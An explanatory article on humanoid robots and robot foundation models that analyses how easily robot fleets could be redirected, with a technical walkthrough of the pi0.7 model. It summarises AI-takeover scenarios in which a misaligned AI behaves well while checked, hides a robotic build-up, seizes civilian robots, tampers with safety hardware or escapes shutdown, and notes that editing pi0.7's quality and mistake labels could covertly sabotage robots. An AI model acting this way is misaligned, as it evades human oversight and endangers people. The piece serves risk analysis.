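# General-purpose humanoid robots and robot foundation models: how easily could they be redirected?

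## Humanoid robots, the models that run them and the question of redirection

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, so that it can work in the same spaces and with the same tools as people. Since 2024, a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, have started putting humanoids to work in factories and warehouses. Over the same period, several laboratories have trained single AI models that can control many kinds of robot. Both groups want a general-purpose machine that can take on a new job through a change of software, without a rebuild. That flexibility would be useful to the owner, but it might also be useful to anyone else who got control of the software.

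Robots do nearly all the welding in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group puts the automated share at 99 percent, with about 6,000 weld spots on each vehicle. A typical welding arm is bolted in place and repeats one set of welds on every body that reaches it. A humanoid robot named Digit also does a single repetitive job at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. It picks plastic bins off small mobile robots and sets them on a conveyor, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). But Digit has legs and two arms, and its maker, Agility, plans for the next model to unload pallets, tend machines and put together kits of parts. The idea is that a robot that moves bins one month can do one of those other jobs the next.

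Suppose an intruder took control of each machine. The arm at BMW is powerful enough to ruin car bodies, stop the line or injure someone inside the fence, but it reaches only a few metres, so the intruder could not use it elsewhere in the building. The robot at GXO is much weaker, but its body can walk to a different place and pick up a different object. The largest arms in the same BMW shop carry 1,000 kilograms, according to BMW Group's *Our Plant*, while the Digit 4 carries about 35 pounds (16 kilograms), according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). To redirect the robot at GXO, the intruder would still need software capable of the new job, a charged battery and a way past the safety barriers behind which Digits have worked so far.

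### Why a factory robot usually has one job

The bare arm in a car plant is less specialised than this comparison makes it look. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", programmable in three or more axes. IEEE's *Industrial robots* uses reprogrammability to distinguish a robot from a single-purpose transfer machine. The arm becomes specialised through the things its owner adds to put it to work.

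OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes how a robot arm is usually set up. An installer fixes a tool, such as a gripper, welding torch or drill, to the end of the arm. A trained worker then switches the robot to manual mode and teaches it the task with a portable control device called a teach pendant. The controller, a computer that powers and directs the arm, stores the task as a program and repeats it for each part, using sensors to check where the arm and the part are. Clamps and conveyors surround the arm, along with a fence or scanner to protect people. Manufacturers tend to have their own programming languages, so programmers often need special training. The arm moves predictably as long as the part and the surroundings stay the same, but a change to either can disrupt its movements.

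ISO has a separate term, "industrial robot system", for the whole assembly of arm, end-effector, supporting equipment and task program. This assembly is task-specific equipment, meaning that its body, tooling and program suit one job or a narrow family of jobs. It remains task-specific even with cameras. At Spartanburg, some of the robots plug holes in the underside of the car after it has been through the paint shop. Each robot photographs a hole, checks that it is round and the right one, inserts a plug and takes another picture to confirm. The robot responds to what its camera picks up, but anyone who wanted it to do another job would first have to give it a different tool.

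Factories do give their robots new jobs, but the change takes time and money. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in 2013 that when the shape of a part changes, factories swap in grippers customised for the task, and that this specialisation greatly increases the time and cost of a changeover. Robots have become somewhat easier to repurpose since then. IFR, the robot industry's federation, counted almost 55,000 new collaborative robots in 2022, about a tenth of that year's installations. Many of these are arms with padding or force sensors that can share a space with workers. Suppliers also sell standard cells that fit quickly into existing production lines. A humanoid should therefore be compared with an arm that a skilled engineer can already repurpose, given new tooling and some time.

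### What a humanoid changes

A humanoid does away with some of the fixed parts. It moves to the work, has hands or simple grippers instead of the welding arm's torch, and uses cameras to locate parts that a factory cell would clamp in a known position. Figure 03, the current robot from the California company Figure, has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, according to BMW Group (2026). A humanoid also carries its own computer, and much of its software is of a familiar networked kind. *SoK*, a review of humanoid security by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), names the Linux operating system, the robotics middleware ROS and over-the-air updates.

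The larger difference is in control. A policy is the program or trained network that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In a welding arm, the policy is more or less a stored list of movements, while in a humanoid much of it comes from training. Agility combines conventional control code with machine learning in its robot Digit. People steer Digit from a distance, known as teleoperation, to record demonstrations of tasks done correctly. The company trains policies on these demonstrations and also uses reinforcement learning, which refines behaviour through feedback on performance, across tens of thousands of simulated scenarios at once. Teleoperation also matters for redirection because a person at the controls can make a robot do a job for which it has no trained policy, though each robot then takes up a person's attention.

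Some of the old physical constraints remain in a new form. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, can be fitted with a paddle, a pincher, a claw or a five-fingered hand, so somebody on site will still need to change the tool for some new jobs. Agility says the battery lasts 90 minutes between charges, so a stolen or hijacked Digit 5 would not get far without a charger.

BMW's plant has moved humanoids from one job to another. In 2025 an earlier Figure robot, Figure 02, placed sheet-metal parts for welding in the body shop. In June 2026 BMW announced that Figure 03 would take unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. But Figure replaced the robot between the two jobs, including its hands, so the case does not show how much of the change new software alone could have achieved.

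### General in body, in policy or in interface

"General-purpose" can refer to at least three properties, and a robot may have one without the others. A body is general if its shape, reach and hands allow it to do many jobs. A policy is general if it can carry out many jobs, including some for which it had little or no specific training. An interface, the means by which a person gives the robot a job, is general if the person can ask for something new in ordinary words, without writing code or laying out a workflow.

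Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, seems to have a general body but not a general policy. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report that the robot's AI cannot generalize to situations outside its training. Its software, rather than its humanoid shape, confines it to one job. According to the same report, the hands were also breaking, which limits the body too.

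An arm on a table can be the reverse case. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), reports that the company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on single arms, pairs of arms and arms on moving bases. If π0 runs on one fixed arm, the policy is broad but the body cannot reach past the edge of the table. The installer could also narrow the interface by tying a start button to one fixed instruction.

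Hi Robot, another system in Kadam and Parsa's survey, has a general interface as its upper layer, which accepts open-ended requests, and corrections while the robot is working, and turns them into short subtasks in words. The lower layer, a π0 controller, carries out the subtasks. If someone replaced π0 with a controller that could only lift bins, the upper layer would still accept requests for a sandwich, but the robot couldn't make one. Digit's interface is much less open. Its customers set up work through Arc, Agility's fleet software, where somebody maps the building and defines the workflow.

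To redirect humanoid robots, an intruder needs a capable body, a suitable policy and an open interface, at least to some degree. The body limits what a robot can physically do. If the policy fits the new job, the intruder doesn't have to steer every robot by hand. An open interface reduces the expertise needed, but it gives access only to skills the robot already has.

The policy is the part that has changed most in recent years. Roboticists used to train a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. A robot foundation model is a large network that learns from data on many tasks, and often many robots, so that one model can control a robot in many jobs. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. A policy's embodiment is the particular body it controls, including its arms, hands, sensors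 and joints. To adapt a model to a new embodiment or task, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of data from that robot or task. A robot succeeds zero-shot if it had no training on whatever was new in the test. This may be the task, the place or the robot, and a claim of zero-shot success is hard to interpret without knowing which.

A robot does not need legs to do any of this. Physical Intelligence runs π0.5, a successor to π0, on a mobile manipulator (a moving base with arms), which can clean up a kitchen or bedroom that is new to it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 transfers skills between two different two-armed set-ups and a humanoid. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than wheeled robots and a bigger safety risk close to people. Makers and market counts differ on whether a wheeled robot with a torso and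 two arms is a humanoid. For redirection it belongs in the same group, although it cannot climb stairs.

A human shape does not make a robot general-purpose. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, from late 2025, describes engineers confining many robots, including humanoids such as Digit, to clearly defined spaces and giving them "one job to do very well".

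### The companies

Agility, based in Oregon, provides Digit as a service along with Arc. It has announced one such contract with Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm, under which the two companies will also look for further jobs for the robot (Agility Robotics, 2026). Figure supplies robots to BMW and wants to sell to households too. Tesla has started making Optimus but does not yet sell it, and is aiming for the first customer deliveries in late 2027 (Lambert, 2026). Boston Dynamics, owned by the Hyundai group, sells a four-legged robot, Spot, and a warehouse machine, Stretch, and is developing a humanoid, Atlas, for factories. 1X makes NEO, a humanoid for the home. The Chinese company Unitree, which joined the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2026, sells four-legged robots and humanoids. As of late 2025, its humanoids were used mostly for research and demonstrations. AgiBot, also Chinese,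 sells legged and wheeled humanoids and has published a large collection of robot training data.

The model developers overlap only partly with the robot makers. Physical Intelligence wants a model that will "control any robot to do any task". It has released the code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of π0. In October 2026 it opened its latest models to outside users through a cloud service, still in beta, where they can upload data, fine-tune a model and run it on their own robots. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini Robotics models and publishes technical reports on them. Nvidia publishes the GR00T models for humanoids and supplies much of what other developers build with, including the simulation tools Omniverse and Isaac, which it lists among the products behind Digit's training. Figure develops its own model, Helix, for its own robots. *Physical AI takes robots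 into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the latest version, from September 2026, is for household work such as folding towels and making beds. Someone who took over a robot could start from published weights instead of training a policy from scratch, but would still have to adapt the policy to the robot's embodiment.

### Two questions about redirection

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, which might be a hostile state, a criminal group or a misaligned AI. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. It may behave well whenever people are checking it, so its makers may not notice the problem until the AI controls something important.

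Whether the warning is right depends first on whether humanoids, and other robots that run on foundation models, are much easier to redirect than task-specific equipment. Redirecting a machine means getting it to do a job other than the one its owner deployed it for, whether the owner or an intruder does it. "Easier" has to mean needing less of something, such as engineering time, demonstrations, new tooling or site visits. A humanoid that needs weeks of data collection and a different hand for a new job has a real but modest advantage over a welding arm, while one that needs only a typed sentence is far easier to redirect.

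The other question is whether there will be enough of these robots to matter. Retaskable capacity, the amount of useful work that existing machines could do at a new job after retasking, depends on the answers to both questions. It would be small for a hundred robots that can do anything, and also for a hundred thousand that can only move bins if the new job is something else. Conventional robots set the baseline for numbers as well. OSHA, citing an IFR estimate, put them at more than two million worldwide at the end of 2018, far more than all the humanoids that companies have shipped to date. If those arms turned out to be nearly as easy to redirect as humanoids, humanoids would for now add only a little to an existing risk.

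## The argument that general-purpose robots are easier to redirect

RAND's warning depends on three claims about general-purpose robots: their bodies can do more kinds of harm than those of specialised robots, shared software lets one change reach many of them, and advanced AI could supply the skill to use them. Vermeer and colleagues make each claim but don't lay the argument out in steps. The warning needs all three because a capable robot isn't a threat of this kind if no intruder can reach it, and an intruder who can reach a fleet but can't get it to do anything new is mostly limited to vandalism.

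### RAND's case

The claim about bodies is based on a cybersecurity principle called least functionality: leaving out every function a system doesn't need limits the damage if somebody hijacks it. Vermeer and colleagues compare a humanoid with a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Someone who hacks the humanoid gets legs, arms and hands instead of a small machine that can roll around a floor. They conclude that general-purpose robots are riskier than specialised ones because an attacker can use the same abilities as the owner.

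On software, they imagine a sophisticated attacker exploiting a single vulnerability that many robots share. The attacker might install malicious code or just send malicious instructions to the AI that controls each robot. The robots would carry these out "with intelligent autonomy", so nobody would have to steer each one.

The skill comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Vermeer and colleagues define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In their worst case, a robot combines high mobility, dexterous manipulation and an onboard computer able to run an AGI model. It could move to a new place, handle objects there and work out what to do even if someone cut its connection to a data centre. Vermeer and colleagues think a robot without that computer would probably be less useful to an adversary with AGI.

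They are fairly careful to present this as a warning about a fleet of robots, and AI to run it, that might exist later. They note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly.

Robots with even some of the dexterity in RAND's worst case don't exist in the millions. RAND's chart of the world's robots adds up autonomous mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. It has no category for humanoids, and most of the machines it counts have no hands. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

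"Software update" is also ambiguous. Handing over control of a robot can take only a few lines of code, but adding a skill requires a working policy that somebody has already developed for the new job. RAND relies on AGI to supply that policy. Without AGI, an intruder who takes over many bin-moving robots can still only use them to move bins.

The claim about bodies holds up best, though it concerns the range of harmful acts more than their severity. RAND's most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, autonomous ground vehicles and drones deliver explosives to the oil and gas tanks there, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. Most of these machines only move themselves or a load from one place to another. A truck is about as specialised as a vacuum cleaner but far more dangerous. Somebody has to put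 the explosives in the truck, though, and RAND doesn't specify who. A human accomplice could do it, and perhaps a humanoid could too. The humanoid matters here because it might do the odd jobs between specialised machines that would otherwise need a person.

### Robots in takeover scenarios

Unlike the other attackers RAND considers, a misaligned AI has no body. It could gain physical power by taking over weapons or existing civilian machines, or by building new industry. Most writers on AI takeover have focused on weapons and new industry, and they make quite different assumptions about robots.

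Taking over weapons may not require robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are unlikely to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because nuclear forces are very averse to risk and would fear a hack. In the post's scenario, the AI first gains power in one country, for instance through a human puppet or a staged coup, and gains control of the weapons along with the government.

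Robots could make a coup easier. In a 2026 post that launched Convergent Robotics, a lab for the safety of AI that acts in the physical world, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that a coup needs soldiers willing to support it. If an army automates enough of its work, the number of people who have to agree falls from thousands to a few at the top. This assumes the army has enough robots that can do soldiers' jobs for the soldiers' refusal not to matter. But the army would have bought those robots for military work, so nobody would need to redirect warehouse humanoids.

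More has been written about new industry. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) observe in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, that many routes to AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure. In the first stage they describe, AI directs human workers, watching through phone cameras and advising each person in real time. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. Robots then build more robots, with their number doubling in perhaps a year at first. Many early robots may be humanoids, because most existing equipment is designed for people, but Davidson and Hadshar expect more efficient shapes to replace them. They also point out that a developer can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, whereas building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect humanoid design.

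*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tells a similar story with dates. In the version that ends in takeover, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 becomes the planner for special economic zones in 2028. It directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The robots are skilled enough to run an economy because a superintelligent AI designed them, and governments and investors have approved all of it. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a recommendation, not a prediction. It puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing to delay it.

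AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) goes further on skill, arguing that AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work, since the machinery would be relatively straightforward to build, and that physical output would then double about once a year. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, another LessWrong post, offers a "wild guess" that a wartime-style conversion of factories could raise humanoid output from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years. The commenter compares this to combat aircraft production in the Second World War, which by their reckoning rose tenfold in a year or two and then roughly doubled each year. At that pace, humanoid output would reach about a million a year after five years, since reaching a billion would take tenfold growth every year.

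None of these industrial scenarios depends on hijacking robots that people already own. The LessWrong post on robotic infrastructure explains why existing robots might still matter. An AI that intends to do without humans needs machines to keep its power and computers running. If it builds them in the open, people can see the project and attack before it is complete. The author thinks microscopic self-replicating machines could avoid this problem, and that perhaps a world that is already fully robotised, with a robot in every household, could too. There would be no suspicious construction phase, because people would have bought the robots themselves. The post describes humanoids mainly as operators of human machinery, with other weapons doing the killing.

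That requires far more robots than anyone has built, and far more skill. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses how many people an AI population would need to keep itself going. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, guesses that it would need tens of millions today. Cotra can imagine millions of robots doing most of the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. At that point, a small number of coerced or willing helpers would be enough for a takeover. Lee, a journalist, doubts that the number could fall that low, because so many jobs are in awkward and scattered places, such as telephone poles, crawl spaces and a mine in Chile.

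Another LessWrong post, *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, considers whether existing robots would add much to the danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI). It leaves the question open even for a world with trillions of robots, more than a hundred for every person alive. A superintelligence may have so many other ways to take over that a ready-made workforce changes little. This argument is reasonable for the most capable AI, but it is much weaker for a criminal group, a state or an AI of roughly human ability. Redirectable robots would add most to the risk if the attacker were skilled enough to use them but would fail without them.

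### From control to useful work

An intruder who got control of a fleet could do little with it without a trained policy, however capable the robots' hardware. Cotra asks whether humanoids are of so little use today because of poor hardware or poor software, and leans towards software. If that is right, every humanoid already in the field becomes more useful as soon as someone writes better software for it. Denain and Rivière give this view some support, noting that software has often made up for weak hardware in robotics and that Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

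An AI that could do robotics research might write that software itself. It could start from published model weights, train a policy in simulation for a particular robot, and send it out as an update. This also weakens RAND's requirement for a powerful onboard computer, because the AI wouldn't have to run on the robot if it could produce a smaller policy that fits the robot's existing computer.

Alt and colleagues disagree that a superintelligent language model would simply "solve" robotics. They think robotics involves many kinds of action that need different abilities, which models will acquire gradually as people deploy and train them in the real world. They point to benchmarks on which models trained on large and varied robot datasets fail at manipulation tasks they haven't seen. If Alt and colleagues are right, an AI could not develop all these abilities in simulation. It would need practice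 on real robots, which takes time and which somebody might notice.

But the robots' owners want that practice to happen. A company that sells household robots will pay to teach them to open doors, carry boxes and use tools, and an intruder who took over a robot would get those skills too. Carrying a box takes the same skill whatever is in it. An AI might therefore need to develop little in secret, at least for jobs made up of ordinary actions in an unusual order.

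Lee's doubts are about robots' bodies, and better software would resolve only some of them. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and human hands have a far better sense of touch than any robot's. A prototype may run for only an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. Lee concedes that very cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. An owner could make those changes over a few years, but an intruder with a hijacked fleet probably couldn't.

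The new job may also need tools and materials that aren't there. A humanoid can pick up tools made for people, and warehouses and homes contain plenty of those. This helps with moving, lifting, opening and breaking things, but not much with making anything complicated. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an American car plant to a different product takes six to ten months, with the owner's full cooperation and a trained workforce. Hijacked robots would face the same shortage of parts and equipment, and their owners would be trying to stop them.

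Those owners can switch the machines off. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup at the end of 2027, but it works through existing institutions instead because people could still "pull the plug". Alt and colleagues reply that shutting down a dispersed fleet may not be simple. Someone might have to visit the robots in many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which would slow the response. A robot with hands might also tamper with its own safety hardware.

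How much this matters depends on how long the new job takes. An attack that lasts 20 minutes could be over before anyone reaches the robots. Work that takes weeks is easier to stop, because the robots have to recharge and people are usually nearby. A warehouse manager can turn off the robots in one building without a national shutdown plan. An AI that wanted months of labour from civilian robots would do better to keep their owners happy. It would then hardly be hijacking the robots, since it would have permission to use them, as Agent-5 does with its factories.

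Fleets are also split among vendors. Someone who took over Figure's update system would get Figure's robots and none of Unitree's. RAND responds that AGI might let an attacker break into many digital systems at scale, and that robots may share a vulnerable component. Many humanoids do run Linux and the middleware ROS. But a flaw in shared software would only give the attacker access. They would still need policies suited to each robot's body, so a divided market makes it harder both to break into the robots and to get them to do what the attacker wants.

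The division may matter less for a state. Vermeer and colleagues worry that Chinese companies could become the main suppliers of robots to the United States, which might let China use them for spying or sabotage at scale. A government that can give orders to a vendor doesn't have to hack that vendor's robots. It would control only its own companies' share of the fleet, but that could be most of the fleet if those companies dominated the market.

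### Putting numbers on a redirected fleet

These objections reduce the amount of work a redirected fleet could do, and they multiply together. The formula below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any of the authors above. It expresses retaskable capacity in worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent is the output of one person working an eight-hour day:

worker-equivalents = N × a × k × p × v × (h/8)

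- N is the number of robots in existence.
- a is the share of them that are working and that whoever is redirecting them can reach.
- k is the share of the new job that the body, with the tools to hand, can physically do.
- p is the chance that the robot finishes a task unaided.
- v is its speed relative to a person.
- h is the number of hours it works in a day.

Switched-off robots and separate vendors lower a, and missing tools lower k. A poor policy lowers p and usually v, and short battery life lowers h.

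The value of p falls quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a robot succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, the steps are independent, and it cannot retry a failed step. It then finishes a task of n steps with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60 percent for 10 steps and 36 percent for 20. To finish 20 steps 90 percent of the time, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time.

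Both assumptions matter a good deal. If the robot notices each failure and can try once more with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99.75 percent and it finishes 20 steps about 95 percent of the time. The robot can pick up a dropped towel and try again, but a dropped glass may break. Failures may also be correlated. If everything works on 95 percent of days and nothing works on the others, the robot finishes 95 percent of its tasks, however long they are. But a robot that can't grip a certain kind of handle will fail on the second try for the same reason.

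Denain and Rivière estimate 16,000 humanoids for 2025. If an intruder can reach a fifth of them, their bodies can do half of the new job, they finish 36 percent of their tasks, and they work at half a person's speed for 12 hours a day, they would provide about 430 worker-equivalents. The inputs other than the number of robots are guesses. A better policy that raised the share of tasks finished to 95 percent would bring the total to about 1,140. At that rate, a million worker-equivalents would take about 14 million humanoids, or 14 months of production in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*.

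Even 430 may be too many, because the formula's use of k assumes that half a job is worth half as much as a whole one. That is reasonable when people can do the rest, and Lee expects most automation to work this way, with a machine doing 95 to 99 percent of a task and a person finishing it. But a hijacked robot may have nobody to help it, and if it can't open a door, it can't do any of the work on the other side. The formula underestimates the harm from sabotage, though, because a single robot that starts a fire does far more damage than its output as a worker would suggest.

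The formula also allows a rough comparison with task-specific equipment. Denain and Rivière put production of robot arms at about 570,000 in 2025, about 36 times the figure for humanoids, and the installed stock of arms is several times larger than that. If k is one half for a humanoid and everything else is equal, a year's output of arms would match a year's output of humanoids once k for the arms reached 1.4 percent. Humanoids would therefore exceed arms only if k for the arms were very close to zero outside their original job.

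For many jobs, a general-purpose robot is easier to redirect than a specialized one. A bolted-down arm can't carry boxes across a building, and neither can any of the tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners. But the comparison depends on which new job the intruder has in mind. An intruder could make an arm weld a different part, or weld the same part badly, and the arm would outperform a humanoid at such work. A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera might be usable for spying, and RAND's proposed restrictions would keep even robots of that kind out of the Oval Office.

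The two kinds of machine also differ in how an intruder could raise a low score. With an arm, the factor nearest zero is usually k, and somebody has to go to the factory with a new tool or base to raise it. With a humanoid, k may be fairly high from the start, and the weak factor is often p. An intruder with a better policy could raise p remotely, on every robot of that model at once.

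## How a robot foundation model turns an instruction into movement

How hard it is for an intruder to obtain a policy for a new job depends on what the policy consists of, which parts the intruder can change, and which computers those parts run on. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, is a useful example because its paper, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), describes the design in enough detail to trace an instruction all the way to the motors. The researchers ran π0.7 on arms with two-fingered grippers, some fixed in place and some on moving bases. A humanoid needs everything π0.7 has and a way to stay upright.

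### From words to motors

π0.7 turns an instruction such as "peel the vegetables" into movements of a two-armed robot using two connected networks, which have about 5 billion parameters, or weights, in total. The larger network, called the backbone, has about 4 billion. It began as Gemma 3, a Google model trained on images and text, so it contained a good deal of information about things like peelers and carrots before it was trained on any robot data. The smaller network, called the "action expert", has 860 million parameters. It takes the backbone's internal activity as input and outputs movements.

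The backbone takes images from up to four cameras: one in front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. It can also use up to six frames of history from each camera, taken a second apart, which helps when the robot has to keep track of what it has already done. The other inputs are the robot's joint positions and a prompt.

An instruction like "peel vegetables" is too broad to guide the next second of movement, so a separate high-level policy, built on the same architecture, breaks the job into subtasks such as "pick up the peeler". It chooses each subtask based on the camera images, the overall task and the previous subtasks. A person can also supply the subtasks by talking the robot through the job.

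The action expert then outputs an action chunk of 50 movements at once. Each movement is a set of target positions for either the joints or the grippers. Most of the robots make 50 movements a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before it switches to a new chunk based on fresh images. The heavier UR5e industrial arms make 20 movements a second, so a chunk covers 2.5 seconds and the robot switches after 0.75 or 1.25 seconds.

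Predicting movements in chunks reduces the build-up of small errors that comes from predicting them one at a time, but it delays the robot's reactions. If a carrot rolls away just after the cameras take a picture, the robot may keep reaching for the old spot for up to about half a second.

Computing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds, depending on how many optional inputs are in use. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, following the old chunk. At 50 movements a second, it makes about six movements during a 127-millisecond computation, and the new chunk has to continue smoothly from there. Physical Intelligence trains the model for this by simulating delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds.

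The last step is a much simpler program called a PD controller. It drives each joint towards its target, pushing harder when the joint is further away and easing off when it is moving fast. If the chunk gives positions for the grippers, a calculation called inverse kinematics first finds the joint angles that would put them there. Nothing in the PD controller is specific to vegetables, so it would follow targets from any other policy in the same way.

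### How the model learns to move

Training uses recordings of robots at work. For each moment in a recording, Physical Intelligence has the camera images, the joint positions, a prompt and the movements that came next. It adjusts the model to make those movements as probable as possible:

max_θ E_D [ log π_θ(A | O, C) ]

- θ is the model's weights, and max_θ means choosing the weights that make the rest of the expression as large as possible.
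- D is the dataset, and E_D is the average over the moments recorded in it.
- π_θ is the policy with those weights, which assigns a probability to any series of movements.
- A is the action chunk, the next 50 movements in the recording.
- O is the recent observations, meaning the images and joint positions up to that moment.
- C is the context, or prompt.
- log is the logarithm, which heavily penalises the model for treating movements that really happened as almost impossible.

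This expression does not measure whether the carrot ends up peeled. The model learns to do what the recordings show in similar circumstances, so its skills depend heavily on what people chose to record.

A chunk for two arms contains hundreds of numbers, so no model could list every possible chunk with its probability. π0.7 instead uses flow matching, which maximises an approximate lower bound on the expression above. The action expert learns to turn random noise into a plausible chunk through a series of corrections.

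In training, the computer takes a real chunk A and some random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them in a random proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The network receives the mixture x and has to predict the direction from the noise to the real movements, which is A − ε. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the squared error of that prediction:

L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(x, τ, O, C) − (A − ε) ‖²

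Here v_θ is the network's prediction and E is the average over recordings, noise and values of τ. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same equations for a network that predicts future visual features. Here, robot movements replace those features.

Suppose the recorded target for one joint is 10 degrees and the noise is 2. With τ at 0.25, the mixture is 4 and the correct direction is 8. When the model later produces a movement, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in five steps. If the noise is again 2 and every prediction is right, the value goes from 2 to 3.6, 5.2, 6.8, 8.4 and 10. The action expert does this for all the joints and all 50 movements at the same time.

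Predicting the movements directly can go badly wrong when there is more than one good way to do something. Suppose half the recordings show the gripper going around the left of a bowl and half show it going around the right. A network trained to minimise squared error on the movements themselves will learn the average, which goes straight into the bowl. A flow-matching network also averages at the start, when x is nearly all noise and fits both routes equally well. But as x moves closer to one route, the other becomes less likely, and the predictions settle on a single way around.

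According to Kadam and Parsa, joining a new action expert to a trained backbone can damage what the backbone learned from the web. Physical Intelligence therefore stops the action expert's training corrections from reaching the backbone. Instead, it trains the backbone to predict a compressed version of the movements as a string of symbols, much as a language model predicts text.

### The prompt

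Earlier models in the series received only a short description of the task. π0.7's prompt has several more parts. Ai and colleagues give the following example for peeling vegetables. Written descriptions replace the subgoal images here.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Source when the robot is working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | peel vegetables | the user |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | the high-level policy or a person |
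| Speed | 8000 | a fairly fast value for this task |
| Quality | 5 | always 5, the highest score |
| Mistake | false | always false |
| Control mode | joint | whoever sets up the robot |
| Subgoal images | the scene after the next step | a separate image model, if in use |

Speed is the number of movements in the whole recording, rounded to the nearest 500, so a lower number means a faster robot. At 50 movements a second, 8,000 movements take 160 seconds.

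The subgoal images show what the cameras should see a few seconds from now. They can include details missing from an instruction like "open the fridge door", such as how the gripper should hold the handle. A 14-billion-parameter image model generates them from the current camera views and the subtask. It generates a new set whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed, while the robot keeps working. The image model learned from web images and videos as well as robot data, so it can sometimes generate an image of a step that no robot has recorded.

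A subgoal image in the prompt makes the action expert's problem easier, because it only has to find the movements that lead from one picture to another. π0.7 learns this so quickly that Physical Intelligence includes subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples. Most of the real images are taken from up to four seconds later in the same recording. The company also uses many generated images, so that the model learns to handle their flaws.

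Physical Intelligence also leaves out other parts of the prompt at random during training, so the finished model can work with whatever parts are available, even if those are just a task instruction and camera images.

### Learning from failures without copying them

The quality and mistake labels let Physical Intelligence train on recordings it would otherwise have to discard. Developers usually keep only good demonstrations, because training teaches a model to reproduce whatever is in the data. π0.7's data includes clumsy demonstrations, failures and many attempts by earlier models.

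Suppose a model is trained on 100 recordings of a robot picking up a peeler, and the peeler slips in 30 of them. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes good attempts from bad, the model maximises its objective by matching the mixture, so it will fumble about 30 percent of the time. If people label the slips as mistakes, the model learns separately how the robot moves when the mistake label is "true" and when it is "false". Setting the label to "false" when the robot is working prompts the model to produce only the movements it learned from good attempts.

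The 30 bad recordings are still useful because both patterns share one network. They show peelers at odd angles and grippers in awkward positions, which perfect demonstrations might never include. The mistake label also applies to segments of a recording, so the good parts of a failed attempt still count as good. Some of the attempts came from models tuned for a single task with reinforcement learning, and π0.7 learns much of their skill by imitating them.

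Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent, with and without the labels. With the labels, the models kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, whereas without them more data could make the model worse. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from one task and depends on people having labelled the recordings reasonably well.

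Physical Intelligence can use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the labels' effect while the robot is working. The model makes one prediction with the labels and one without, then shifts its output further in the direction the labels changed it.

A saboteur who could edit the prompt might also use these labels, setting quality to 1 and mistake to "true". The model was trained on many examples with such labels, so the robot would probably do its usual job badly, and its owner might take this for an ordinary fault.

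### What a humanoid adds

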